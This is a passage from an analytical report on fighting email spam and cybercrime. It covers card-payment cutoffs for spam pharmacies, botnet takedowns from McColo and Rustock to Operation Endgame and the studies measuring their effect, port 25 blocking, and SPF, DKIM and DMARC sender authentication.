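Even so, the pharmacies were under strain. Savage wrote in the comments on the Krebs on Security article that two programs, RxCashCow and CashAdmin, had basically shut down and that fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled. Card processing had cost RX-Promotion 13.2% of its revenue in 2010. If that cost had doubled and nothing else had changed, the owners' share would have fallen from 16.3% to 3.1%. Savage expected the surviving programs to cut the commissions they paid to affiliates, which would have passed part of the loss on to the spammers.

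A similar disruption had already affected fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying to remove infections they may not have. Krebs on Security's *Huge Decline in Fake AV Following Credit Card Processing Shakeup* (2011) linked a steep fall in these programs to a shortage of companies willing to process their payments. A reader cautioned that detection figures cover only what antivirus companies already know how to detect.

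### How the sellers responded

Sellers' most direct defense was to keep investigators from completing a purchase. Some pharmacies called new customers or asked for identity documents, and others accepted orders only from existing customers. These checks made investigations slower and more expensive, but they also drove away real buyers. After one program began requiring photo ID in January 2012, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Repeat orders made up at most about 30% of sales in the leaked pharmacy records, so a program that turned away all new customers would lose most of its revenue.

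Other sellers exploited the fact that only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Two sellers of pirated software dropped the products of the company behind the campaign but continued to sell other brands. They kept using the same banks, although the owners of those brands could have complained too. Some pharmacies began to replace Viagra with its generic equivalent, even though customers might not recognize the name.

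Sellers also began to disguise their transactions. Most pharmacy payments had carried the correct merchant category code in 2010. After Visa singled out pharmacies in its new rules, the share fell sharply, and in the last two months of the study about 70% were mislabeled, for example as cosmetics or groceries. The blacklist that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed relied on these codes, so it would probably have missed most of the pharmacy payments.

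Some programs ran their payments through the accounts of unrelated businesses, including a car rental agency in Spain. This was riskier because mislabeling the payments was itself a violation. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

By 2016, sellers could pay intermediaries to help them avoid complaints. In a talk titled *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016), Damon McCoy, lead author of *Priceless*, described intermediaries that processed payments for counterfeit shops and shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. These services had become essential to the shops' profits, which suggests that brand owners were still causing the shops real difficulty.

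### Card networks and scam merchants in 2025 and 2026

The complaint route is still in use. IACC's *RogueBlock* page says the portal has led to the closure of more than 5,000 merchant accounts, affecting over 200,000 websites, or about 40 per account. Visa replaced its 2011 program with a broader one in May 2023, according to CCBill's *Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)*, and Visa still puts online pharmacies in its highest risk tier.

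The card networks now also look for scam merchants without waiting for a brand owner to complain. Visa's scam disruption team searches transaction data for suspicious patterns and refers cases to the acquiring banks, which investigate and close the accounts. Visa reported in 2025 that the team had identified $1.6 billion in attempted fraud in about a year and helped to remove more than 25,000 scam merchants. Visa does not say how many of them returned under other names, so these figures measure the team's activity better than its effect on fraud.

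Merchant accounts remain hard to replace. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025) describes fake online shops whose operators keep spare domain names for when they lose one. AI tools have made the websites even easier to produce. But merchant accounts are still costly to obtain, so operators use transaction laundering to hide which websites use them.

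Some intermediaries have helped them. Payments Dive reports that Humboldt Merchant Services, an American sales organization, agreed in September 2026 to pay $12 million to settle a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that Humboldt had processed about $100 million through more than 1,000 sham accounts between 2021 and 2023. Humboldt admitted no wrongdoing. *Priceless* gives 10% as a typical fee for high-risk processing in 2012. At that rate, Humboldt would have taken in about $10 million before costs, so the settlement takes away the gain but adds little further punishment.

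Penalties do not always change a processor's behavior. The FTC (2026) reports that in May 2026 a court imposed $6.5 million in sanctions on the processor Cliq and its co-defendants for violating a 2015 order. Cliq had ignored evidence of shell companies and accepted applications that listed obviously false websites. National Law Review adds that Cliq had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on Mastercard's list of high-risk merchants, which acquirers are supposed to check before they open an account.

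Eurojust (2025) reported that European authorities arrested 18 people in November 2025 in an operation against a €300 million fraud involving fake online subscriptions. Five of the suspects were executives at German payment companies.

### Cryptocurrency as a substitute

Cutting off card payments is only useful if customers will not pay another way. Programs that lost card processing around 2012 tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. Savage wrote that their sales fell by about 90%, because American customers were unfamiliar with the alternatives and would not use them.

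He made an exception for buyers who were afraid or highly motivated. Victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays, will go to some trouble to follow instructions, as will people looking for oxycodone. Another reader of the article, a retired American in the Philippines, wrote that one of his online pharmacies could not accept cards but still shipped his medicines promptly.

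Fraudsters now take much of their money in cryptocurrency. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* cites FBI figures of 181,565 complaints and more than $11 billion in losses, an average of about $60,000 per complaint. Burns Koven (2026), testifying for the analysis company Chainalysis, estimated that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion worldwide in 2025.

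Most of this is a different business from selling pills. The average payment to a cryptocurrency scam was $2,764 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, more than 20 times the value of a typical GlavMed order. Many of these scams work by winning a victim's trust or impersonating someone the victim already trusts. The scammer can then explain how to buy and send cryptocurrency, which a spammer hoping for a quick $100 sale has no opportunity to do.

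These figures do not show how many online pharmacies now take cryptocurrency. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that the company's totals generally leave out crimes such as ordinary drug trafficking, where cryptocurrency is only the means of payment. But the growth of cryptocurrency scams shows that cutting off card payments is a weak remedy for fraud in which victims will follow complicated instructions.

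### Lawful sellers who lose their accounts

Because mistakes cost the acquiring bank money, it has a reason to drop any merchant that might cause trouble, even a lawful one. Digital Transactions reported anecdotal evidence that this happened during Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign of the 2010s against banks and processors that served suspected fraudsters. Acquirers were reportedly closing more accounts than they otherwise would have, to avoid attention from regulators.

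*Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) describes the effect on sex workers and sellers of legal pornography. Up to 4% of sales in adult services may end in chargebacks, compared with less than 1% for a low-risk business. Large companies can pay for specialized high-risk processing, but independent sellers usually cannot, and they may lose their accounts without warning even if none of their customers has ever disputed a charge.

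Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub in December 2020, after accusations that it hosted videos of sexual abuse. Pornhub responded by deleting more than 10 million videos. But Beebe argues that there is no evidence the cut-off reduced the amount of child abuse material online, and that it took income away from independent performers who had done nothing wrong.

In July 2025, the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. Mastercard replied in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (Mastercard, 2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said, "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve, which owns Steam, said it had told the payment processors that it aimed to distribute legal games. According to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment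 processors and adult content* (2025), the processors rejected this, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

Both accounts could be true. A network can write a broad rule and leave banks and processors to enforce it, and they interpret it cautiously because they would have to pay the fines. The seller loses access to payments, but no company accepts responsibility for the decision.

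American regulators have taken up the complaint, mainly on behalf of people who say they lost services because of their politics or religion. In March 2026, the FTC warned Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe that denying service in ways customers could not reasonably expect might break the law. In October, PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political 'Debanking'* (2026) reported a federal regulator's finding that some of the largest banks had let political concerns influence whom they served. Banks have strongly denied such accusations.

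The FTC therefore wants payment companies to keep fraudsters out without excluding lawful customers. Nuvei, a payment processor, agreed to pay $4.85 million over allegations that it had knowingly served a tech support scam. Writing about the case in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Ferguson and Meador (2026) argue that processors should be liable if they knew about a fraud, should have known, or deliberately avoided finding out. If processors were liable for every dishonest merchant, they would have to turn away new and unproven businesses.

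The complaints of 2011 and 2012 came fairly close to this standard. Each relied on a test purchase that linked a particular account to a particular sale, so they posed little risk to lawful pharmacies. Visa's capital requirement was less precise because it limited which banks could sign up any new online pharmacy, licensed or not.

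## Taking botnets offline: McColo, Rustock and later operations

Taking down a botnet is meant to stop spam from being sent, whereas closing merchant accounts cuts off the money from it. A botnet's infected computers send spam only while a command server, which the operator uses to direct them, supplies templates and addresses. A takedown disconnects, seizes or takes over the command servers or the domain names that lead to them. The computers stay infected, so the botnet can resume as soon as the operator regains contact.

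How hard it is to take a botnet offline depends mostly on how the infected computers look for their server. If the malware contains a domain name, the operator can rent a new server anywhere and point the name to it, but malware that contains only fixed internet addresses will keep trying the old ones. Some malware also has a backup method. Later versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 domain names a day and looked for instructions there. *Beheading Hydras*, by Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, describes how a coalition of defenders had to register all of those names before the operator could.

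### McColo, November 2008

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. It used American postal addresses, but whoever controlled it was based in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, had been warning about the company for several years. McColo's customers included fake pharmacies, sites with child abuse images and the operators of several large botnets. Complaints achieved nothing, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

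The Washington Post then investigated McColo and showed its findings to Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet. Both withdrew service, and McColo went offline on November 11, 2008. Six major botnets lost their command servers, and spam fell immediately worldwide.

Estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%, and argued that most of the low estimates came from mail systems that counted spam only after a blocklist had removed the bulk of it. Suppose, for example, that a mail server receives 100,000 spam messages a day, 80,000 of them from botnets. Its blocklist stops 95% of the botnet messages and none of the others, so 24,000 messages get through. If 60,000 of the botnet messages disappear, delivery attempts fall by 60%, but the number of messages that get through falls by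 only 12.5%, to 21,000.

Clayton examined seven weeks of mail, from October 6 to November 24, at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail was fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Before the disconnection, spam volume varied enormously from day to day, which suggested that a few large senders were responsible. Afterward it was much lower and much steadier.

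The number of messages caught fell far more for some of the provider's defenses than for others. For certain customers, the provider rejected mail sent to nonexistent addresses. This check had caught 900,000 messages on some days, but after the disconnection it caught only about 50,000. Anyone who measured spam by this check alone could have reported a drop of more than 90%.

Blocklist rejections also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Much of the lost spam was therefore of a kind that blocklists already caught, and people whose mail providers used blocklists would have noticed less of a change. However, the blocklist data cover only a few of the provider's customers and the first half of November. Across all customers, the checks ahead of the content filter stopped about 43% of spam after the disconnection, which is within the earlier range of 32% to 56%.

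On Saturday, November 15, McColo found a reseller that connected it to the network of Telia, a European company. Telia canceled the connection within hours, but in that time the botnets started sending spam again, because the infected computers had kept trying to reach their old servers.

The operators also had other hosts they could use. Many of their command servers had been at another American host, Intercage, until it went offline shortly before McColo did. Some servers were now moving to Russia. Spamhaus expected the operators to infect many new computers with malware that did not depend on McColo's addresses, and predicted that the drop in spam would not last. Nadji and colleagues report that spam returned to normal levels as the botnets moved to other hosting companies.

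A server costs little to replace, so most of the harm to the operators came from losing contact with computers they had already infected. That harm was greatest for botnets whose malware could not find a new server by itself. Spamhaus assumed that the disconnection had also disrupted any police investigations of McColo's customers.

### Rustock, March 2011

Rustock, whose random domain names had filled the bank researchers' spam feeds, could not be taken offline in the same way because it did not depend on one host. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that it had more than 100 command servers, all but two in the United States and many at small hosting companies. The average server had been running for 251 days.

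Rustock was vulnerable because its malware relied on fixed internet addresses, but defenders had to cut off all of them at about the same time. Otherwise, the operator might use a server that still worked to send the infected computers a new list of addresses.

Microsoft had taken down a smaller botnet, Waledac, in February 2010 by persuading a court to give it 276 domain names. That legal route did not allow it to seize physical property. For Rustock, Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich used the Lanham Act, the American trademark law that brand owners use against counterfeit handbags and pirated DVDs. In some circumstances, the act lets them seize infringing goods without warning, with a court hearing several days later.

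Rustock's spam advertised lotteries that misused Microsoft's name and fake versions of Viagra, a Pfizer trademark. Boscovich argued that the command servers probably held the templates for these messages, so their hard drives were evidence of the trademark infringement. Pfizer supported the case with test purchases from the advertised pharmacies.

The operation against Rustock took about six months to plan. According to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets*, US marshals and Microsoft representatives arrived on March 16, 2011, at five hosting companies that had servers in seven cities. They took or copied hard drives while network companies cut off the servers' addresses. Dutch police dealt with part of the system abroad. The court also gave Microsoft more than 1,500 domain names that Rustock could have used as a fallback, and a Chinese agency blocked the registration of others. The Composite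 Blocking List recorded Rustock's output falling to essentially zero at 14:45 GMT.

Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, criticized the legal method, telling Krebs on Security that a hard drive, unlike a counterfeit handbag, may contain information unrelated to the case. He wanted a separate procedure for botnet cases, with privacy protections. Wholesale Internet, a Kansas City company that hosted 16 of the command servers, said it had never heard of Rustock before the raid. Two organizations that track botnets replied that they had sent the company several reports over the previous six months.

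### Did spam fall by a third or by 2%?

According to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011), Symantec found that daily spam volume fell from about 52 billion messages to 33 billion within a week, a drop of 37%. This seems to contradict the figure for the whole of March, when volume was down by only about 2%.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different dates. March includes 16 days up to and including the takedown. If volume had been 52 billion a day on those days and 33 billion on the remaining 15, the month would have averaged about 43 billion a day, 2% below a February average of about 44 billion. The two figures are therefore compatible if spam was unusually heavy just before the raid. They are also compatible with a partial recovery by the end of the month.

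Symantec favored the second explanation and said other botnets had increased their output. The largest, Bagle, was sending 8.31 billion messages a day, mostly for pharmacies. But Symantec also described Bagle's output as very consistent, so the botnet may already have been sending much of this spam.

Rustock was also sending less spam by the time of the takedown. Symantec estimated that its output had fallen from 44.1 billion messages a day at the end of 2010, or 47.5% of all spam, to 13.82 billion, or 28.5%. The first week's drop of 19 billion was larger than Rustock's entire output by this estimate, so the takedown can hardly explain the whole drop.

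CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* cites estimates from another security company, Commtouch, that spam fell from 150 billion messages a day before the takedown to 94 billion in early 2012. Commtouch's starting figure is almost three times Symantec's, which shows how uncertain the totals are. By Commtouch's numbers, Rustock had sent 30 billion messages a day, so its disappearance accounts for little more than half of the decline of 56 billion. Spam had also peaked in May 2010 and had been falling for ten months before the raid, according to CircleID.

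The effect on Rustock itself was clearer. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011) reports that the number of infected computers fell from over 1.6 million at the end of March to just over 700,000 in June. Updated security software removed the malware from some machines, and many owners reinstalled their operating systems. The operators remained free, but the botnet was still inactive in July. If they had regained contact by then, they would have controlled fewer than half of the computers infected in March.

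### Twelve takedowns compared

Both cases show why it is risky to judge a takedown by comparing spam volume before and after. Volume swings widely for other reasons, and the measured effect depends on who measures it. In the 2015 paper *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues tried to address the first problem by estimating the effects of 12 takedowns in one statistical model.

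Their data came from a spam trap, a mail domain whose addresses nobody had ever published or used. Between 2005 and 2014 it received more than 127 billion messages from over 440 million internet addresses. The researchers matched senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. These providers covered more than 80% of the major broadband markets in those countries.

The researchers wanted to compare providers of different sizes, so they did not simply count messages. For each provider and week they calculated what they called "wickedness":

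wickedness = internet addresses sending spam ÷ number of customers

This is a rough measure of the share of customers with an infected computer. Defining it by the number of messages gave essentially the same results. In most weeks a provider's level barely changed, but occasionally it jumped. At one provider in Pakistan, it rose more than 800-fold in one week in April 2011.

The model is autoregressive, which means that it predicts each week's value mainly from the week before. In simplified form:

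ln W(this week) = b × ln W(last week) + other factors + takedown terms + error

W is a provider's wickedness, and b is close to 1. The other factors are national income per person, spam levels in the region, an estimate of malicious traffic reaching the provider, and two measures of the provider's position in the network of internet connections. The researchers used an error distribution that allows occasional extreme jumps, so that a few extreme weeks would not dominate the results.

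The model has seven terms for each takedown, one for the week it happened and one for each of the next six weeks. Each term applies only in its own week, and its coefficient measures how far wickedness moved from what the rest of the model predicted. Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient c corresponds to a proportional change of e^c − 1. To get the cumulative effect, the researchers added the coefficients, treating any that were not statistically significant as zero, and then converted the sum.

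The paper prints only the resulting percentages, but it is easy to work backward. For Rustock:

- The first-week coefficient must have been about −0.226, because e^−0.226 is 0.798, a fall of 20.2%.
- All seven coefficients must add up to about −0.150, because e^−0.150 is 0.861, a fall of 13.9%.
- The six later coefficients therefore add up to about +0.076, a rise of roughly 8% from the level after the first week.

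The same calculation for McColo gives a 17.4% fall in wickedness in the first week, then a rise of about 75% from that lower level. After six weeks, wickedness was 44.6% above what the model would otherwise have predicted.

| Takedown | Date | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Nov. 2008 | Disconnection | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | Dec. 2009 | Takeover of command servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
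| Waledac | March 2010 | Disconnection | Not significant | −3.5% |
| SpamIt | Oct. 2010 | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab (overlaps with SpamIt) | Oct. 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock | March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood (overlaps with Rustock) | April 2011 | Disconnection | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | Sept. 2011 | Disconnection | +6.4% | +31.6% |
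| Kelihos variant | April 2012 | Disconnection | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum (overlaps with Hermes-Carberp) | July 2012 | Disconnection | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | Jan. 2013 | Disconnection | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the 12 takedowns reduced spam in the first week, but only two of them, Bredolab and Rustock, still showed a reduction at six weeks. The Waledac takedown also showed a reduction at six weeks, though it had shown no significant effect at first. No takedown showed a significant effect beyond six weeks.

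In both of the lasting cases, the authorities had physically seized the servers. Edwards and colleagues point this out but are careful not to call it the cause. Two cases are very few, and other events close in time complicate both results. SpamIt had closed four weeks before the Bredolab takedown. The model cannot separate events so close together, so part of the 17.2% reduction may reflect the loss of a major customer for spam. The Coreflood takedown came four weeks after Rustock's, and the combined estimate for the six weeks after that is an increase of 13.8%.

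The large increases also call for caution, though some have a plausible explanation. Mariposa's operators, for example, regained control of their botnet and attacked several internet providers. According to Nadji and colleagues, the operators had bribed a registrar to return their domain names. But the model's estimate of a takedown's effect includes any change in those weeks that its other terms do not explain, so the result for Virut does not establish that disconnecting it more than doubled the number of computers sending spam.

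McColo's first-week figure of 17.4% is also far below the 60% that Spamhaus measured. One likely reason is that the model counts each provider once a week, whatever its size, so a large fall at a few big providers affects the model's estimate less than the world total. The spam trap may also have received a different mix of spam.

The effects of takedowns varied by place. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam levels had fallen significantly in South America and risen elsewhere. After McColo went offline, they fell in Belarus but rose in Romania, Hungary and Russia. Edwards and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that operators who lose computers in one region may look for new ones in another.

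Nadji and colleagues had been more hopeful in 2013. They examined 45 active botnets and estimated that defenders could probably disable 42 of them just by taking control of domain names. Edwards and colleagues reply that this work looked at periods of about two weeks, which may be too short to see a botnet recover through a new channel. They estimate that the McColo and Grum takedowns would also have looked successful in the first week.

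### Two turning points in the long decline

Edwards and colleagues also used the data to estimate when their model's coefficients changed. They tested versions with no break, one break and two breaks, using a measure that penalizes extra complexity. The version with two breaks, in December 2010 and June 2012, fitted best. They did not have the computing power to test for more than two.

They tentatively connect the first break with better filtering and the second with the pressure on card payments. They conclude that such measures probably drove the overall decline in spam more than botnet takedowns did. The dates are consistent with that view, since the first break came three months before the Rustock raid. But the model dates changes without identifying their causes, and other events happened around the same time. SpamIt had closed in October 2010, and Rustock stopped sending for a while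 around the end of December, according to the Composite Blocking List.

The second break is less certain because all the data came from a single spam trap. The researchers' figures followed the same general pattern as Spamhaus's until mid-2012. Spamhaus then recorded a brief rise, while the trap's figures fell further. The researchers think spammers may have changed tactics in ways the trap did not pick up. They also acknowledge that the trap may have attracted only a few unsophisticated gangs. The two sources diverge at about the time of the second break, so some of that break may reflect a change in which spam reached the trap.

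### Blocking mail from home connections

Internet providers can stop infected computers from sending spam without finding the command server. They can block port 25, the numbered channel on which mail servers receive messages from one another. Most people don't need to use port 25 from home, because their mail program sends each message to their provider or mailbox company, usually on a different port and with a password, and that company's server delivers it. An infected computer often connects directly to the recipient's mail server on port 25.

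If the provider blocks outgoing connections on port 25 from its home customers, infected computers on those connections can't deliver spam directly. The block works against every botnet at once, and it keeps working if a botnet's operator finds a new command server. The few customers who run their own mail servers can ask for an exception. Companies that receive mail can similarly reject direct deliveries using Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist, which lists home connections and other addresses that should not deliver mail directly. The British provider in Clayton's study was already using this list for some customers.

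Brazil was one of the world's largest sources of spam in 2009. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee brought the main providers and the telecommunications regulator together, and the providers blocked port 25 nationwide during 2012 and early 2013. Brazil then dropped out of the top ten in the Composite Blocking List's ranking of countries.

This is a good result, but a ranking also depends on what happens in other countries. A computer behind the block may also still be infected and available for other crimes, even though it no longer shows up in statistics based on spam. The Edwards study has the same problem because its model had no term for port 25 blocking. Where providers introduced the block, the study's measure of infection would have fallen even if nobody had cleaned any computers.

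Botnet operators can get around port 25 blocking by sending spam through ordinary mail accounts. Rustock apparently did this before its takedown. According to eWeek, its command servers gave infected computers logins for Hotmail accounts, and the connection to Hotmail was encrypted, which helped hide the spam from network monitoring. But this method needs a supply of working accounts, and the mailbox provider can limit or close them. The block therefore makes spammers depend on companies that can observe their behavior.

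### Emotet and botnets that rebuild each other

By the late 2010s, many botnet operators earned money by selling access to infected computers. Emotet, the best-known example, spread through email attachments. Its operators let other criminals install malware on the computers it had infected, and some of that malware led to ransomware attacks.

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet's command servers. Infected computers then connected to servers under police control, and German police sent them an update that removed the malware on April 25, 2021. This went further than the Rustock operation, which had left malware removal to software companies and the computers' owners.

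Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, Trickbot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had infected. Trickbot had itself recovered from a takedown in 2020, according to ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown*. The police had removed Emotet from its old computers, but its developers could still write new software, and another criminal group could distribute it for them.

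A third botnet of this kind, Qakbot, was sending phishing emails again about three months after police took it down in 2023. ITPro described the new campaign as still in its infancy, so a quick return does not mean an operation has regained its former size.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which began in 2024, is partly a response to this problem. Police forces, mostly in Europe and North America, take down several related services in the same week and return for further rounds. The operation concentrates on the malware that criminals use to get into computers, including loaders, which install other malware, and infostealers, which collect passwords. This malware spreads partly by email, but selling goods through spam is no longer the main concern.

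Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* lists the targets of Operation Endgame's first round, and Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) covers the 2025 rounds. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) gives the results for June 2026, and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) reports the latest round.

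| Round | Main targets | Servers taken down or disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Smokeloader, Trickbot, Pikabot, Bumblebee | About 100 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, Trickbot, WarmCookie | About 300 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 |

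Police targeted several malware families more than once. Trickbot and Bumblebee were targets in both May 2024 and May 2025. Europol said, in a statement reprinted in Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*, that the second round was aimed partly at successor groups that had emerged after the first. Police took down StealC servers in June 2026 and another 102 five months later. Some of the 102 may have been missed in the first round, but in either case StealC had survived it.

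DanaBot, one of the targets from May 2025, had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Latrodectus, another May target, also came back. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2025 linked 370 command servers to it, ranking it 14th among malware families.

The total number of command servers does not show a clear effect either. Spamhaus found 13,720 in the second half of 2024, 17,258 in the first half of 2025 and 21,425 in the second half of 2025, so the total rose during 2025, when two large Endgame rounds took place. Spamhaus' next *Botnet Threat Update* reported a 30% fall to 14,952 in the first half of 2026.

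This decline is hard to credit to Endgame, because more than a third of it came from Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals often misuse and that was not among the main targets listed above. Spamhaus had linked Cobalt Strike to 3,451 servers in the previous period. That number fell by 68%, which accounts for about 2,350 of the 6,473 servers that disappeared.

Hosting companies may have contributed. Arnold (2026) reports in Spamhaus's *Botnet Spotlight* that the number of active command servers fell by 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google in the second half of 2025, which suggests that these companies were dealing with abuse faster. But he expected the servers to move to less careful companies, because criminals' demand for hosting had not changed.

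Arnold also thinks arrests make a difference. After police arrested the alleged developer of VenomRAT in November 2025, Arnold expected a lasting decline in that malware. Latrodectus had returned after a takedown, which he saw as support for an old saying that takedowns without arrests only make criminals smarter. Older cases fit this view less well. Rustock stayed inactive while its operators were free, and in the Edwards study spam rose after the Hermes-Carberp arrest. An arrest removes skills and contacts that are harder to replace than a server, but only if the operation depends on the person arrested.

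### How long the effects last

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few studies that have followed individual malware operations after a takedown. It used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software to track Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, three operations that the authorities had targeted in late 2015. The operations partly moved elsewhere and partly carried on despite the takedowns. All three distributed malware through many servers, which made it difficult for any one hosting company to stop them.

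The most detailed recent measurements of takedowns concern DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Websites sell these attacks from a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after the authorities seized 49 of the sites' domain names in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The first wave took half of the market's working sites offline.

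More than half of the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those from the second wave came back, typically within two days. New domain names were as easy to get as they had been for spammers in 2010. But the returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, even though their new names closely resembled the old ones.

The first wave of seizures reduced DDoS attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. The second had almost no measurable effect. *Taking Down Booters*, a later summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, says that the recovery came from many smaller services, while two major sites had survived both waves. The seizures did lasting damage to individual sellers, some of whom left the business, but customers could still buy attacks from others.

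European police operations have had both lasting and short-lived effects. LockBit, a group that rents ransomware to other criminals, tried several times to rebuild in 2025 after a takedown the year before, with limited success according to Europol. A leak of its internal data in May 2025 damaged it further. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that carries out DDoS attacks for political reasons, lost more than 100 servers in July 2025 and quickly recovered. LockBit has had more trouble recovering because it must slowly regain the trust of its criminal customers, whereas NoName057(16) relies on volunteers who share its politics and mainly had to replace its servers. Ransomware as a whole continued to grow, with more than 120 brands active in 2025.

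Advertising had one of the longer effects on record. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google ads that warned people searching for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the ads cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept increasing. The effect disappeared shortly after the ads ended.

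## Sender authentication: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Closing merchant accounts and disconnecting servers took away things spammers needed. Sender authentication instead lets a mailbox provider (a company that receives and stores email for users) check which domain is responsible for a message. Without this check, the provider cannot hold a domain responsible for spam, because anyone could have forged the name.

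An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address when it connects, and notices about failed deliveries go there. The From address is part of the message, and the recipient sees it. The sending server also has its own internet address. The basic mail protocol does not check whether any of these match, so a rented server in Brazil can send a message with an envelope address at one domain and a From address at a bank.

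The From and envelope addresses often differ for innocent reasons. For example, if a shop hires a mailing company to send its newsletter, the shop's name appears in the From line, but the envelope address belongs to the mailing company, which deals with failed deliveries. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*, accepts that the freedom to use any domain name is sometimes desirable, but calls it a major obstacle to reducing spam.

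Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, together fill this gap. All three use the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that browsers use to find websites. Anyone can read the entries for a domain, but normally only the domain's owner can change them.

### SPF: a list of permitted servers

SPF dates from 2003. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may use it in envelope addresses. A typical record looks like this:

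```
example.com  TXT  "v=spf1 mx ip4:192.0.2.0/28 include:mailservice.example -all"
```

The parts after the version number have the following meanings:

- `mx` permits the servers that receive the domain's own mail.
- `ip4:192.0.2.0/28` permits a block of 16 internet addresses.
- `include:mailservice.example` permits every server that the mailing company permits in its own SPF record.
- `-all` means that any other server fails the check. With `~all`, the result would be a "softfail", meaning that the server is probably not authorized.

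When a server connects, the receiving server looks up the SPF record for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the record lists the connecting server's address. It can do this before it receives any of the message text. But SPF doesn't check the From address, so a message can pass while showing the recipient a different domain.

### DKIM: a signature on the message

Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe a check that does not depend on which server delivers the message. The sending organization creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the DNS.

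For each message, the mail server computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text and of selected header lines such as From and Subject. It signs this with the private key and adds the result to the message as a header:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=example.com; s=may2026;
                h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
```

The receiving server then checks the signature in three steps:

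1. It reads the signing domain (`d`) and the name of the key (`s`).
2. It fetches the public key from the corresponding DNS entry:

```
may2026._domainkey.example.com  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBg..."
```

3. It computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

A valid DKIM signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since. But the signing domain does not have to match the domain in the From address, so a spammer can put a bank's address in the From line and sign the message with a key for another domain.

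### DMARC: a match with the visible address

DMARC connects the other two checks to the address the recipient sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the From address. By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organization, so `mail.example.com` matches `example.com`. The domain's owner can require an exact match instead.

The owner also publishes a policy:

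```
_dmarc.example.com  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:dmarc-feedback@example.com"
```

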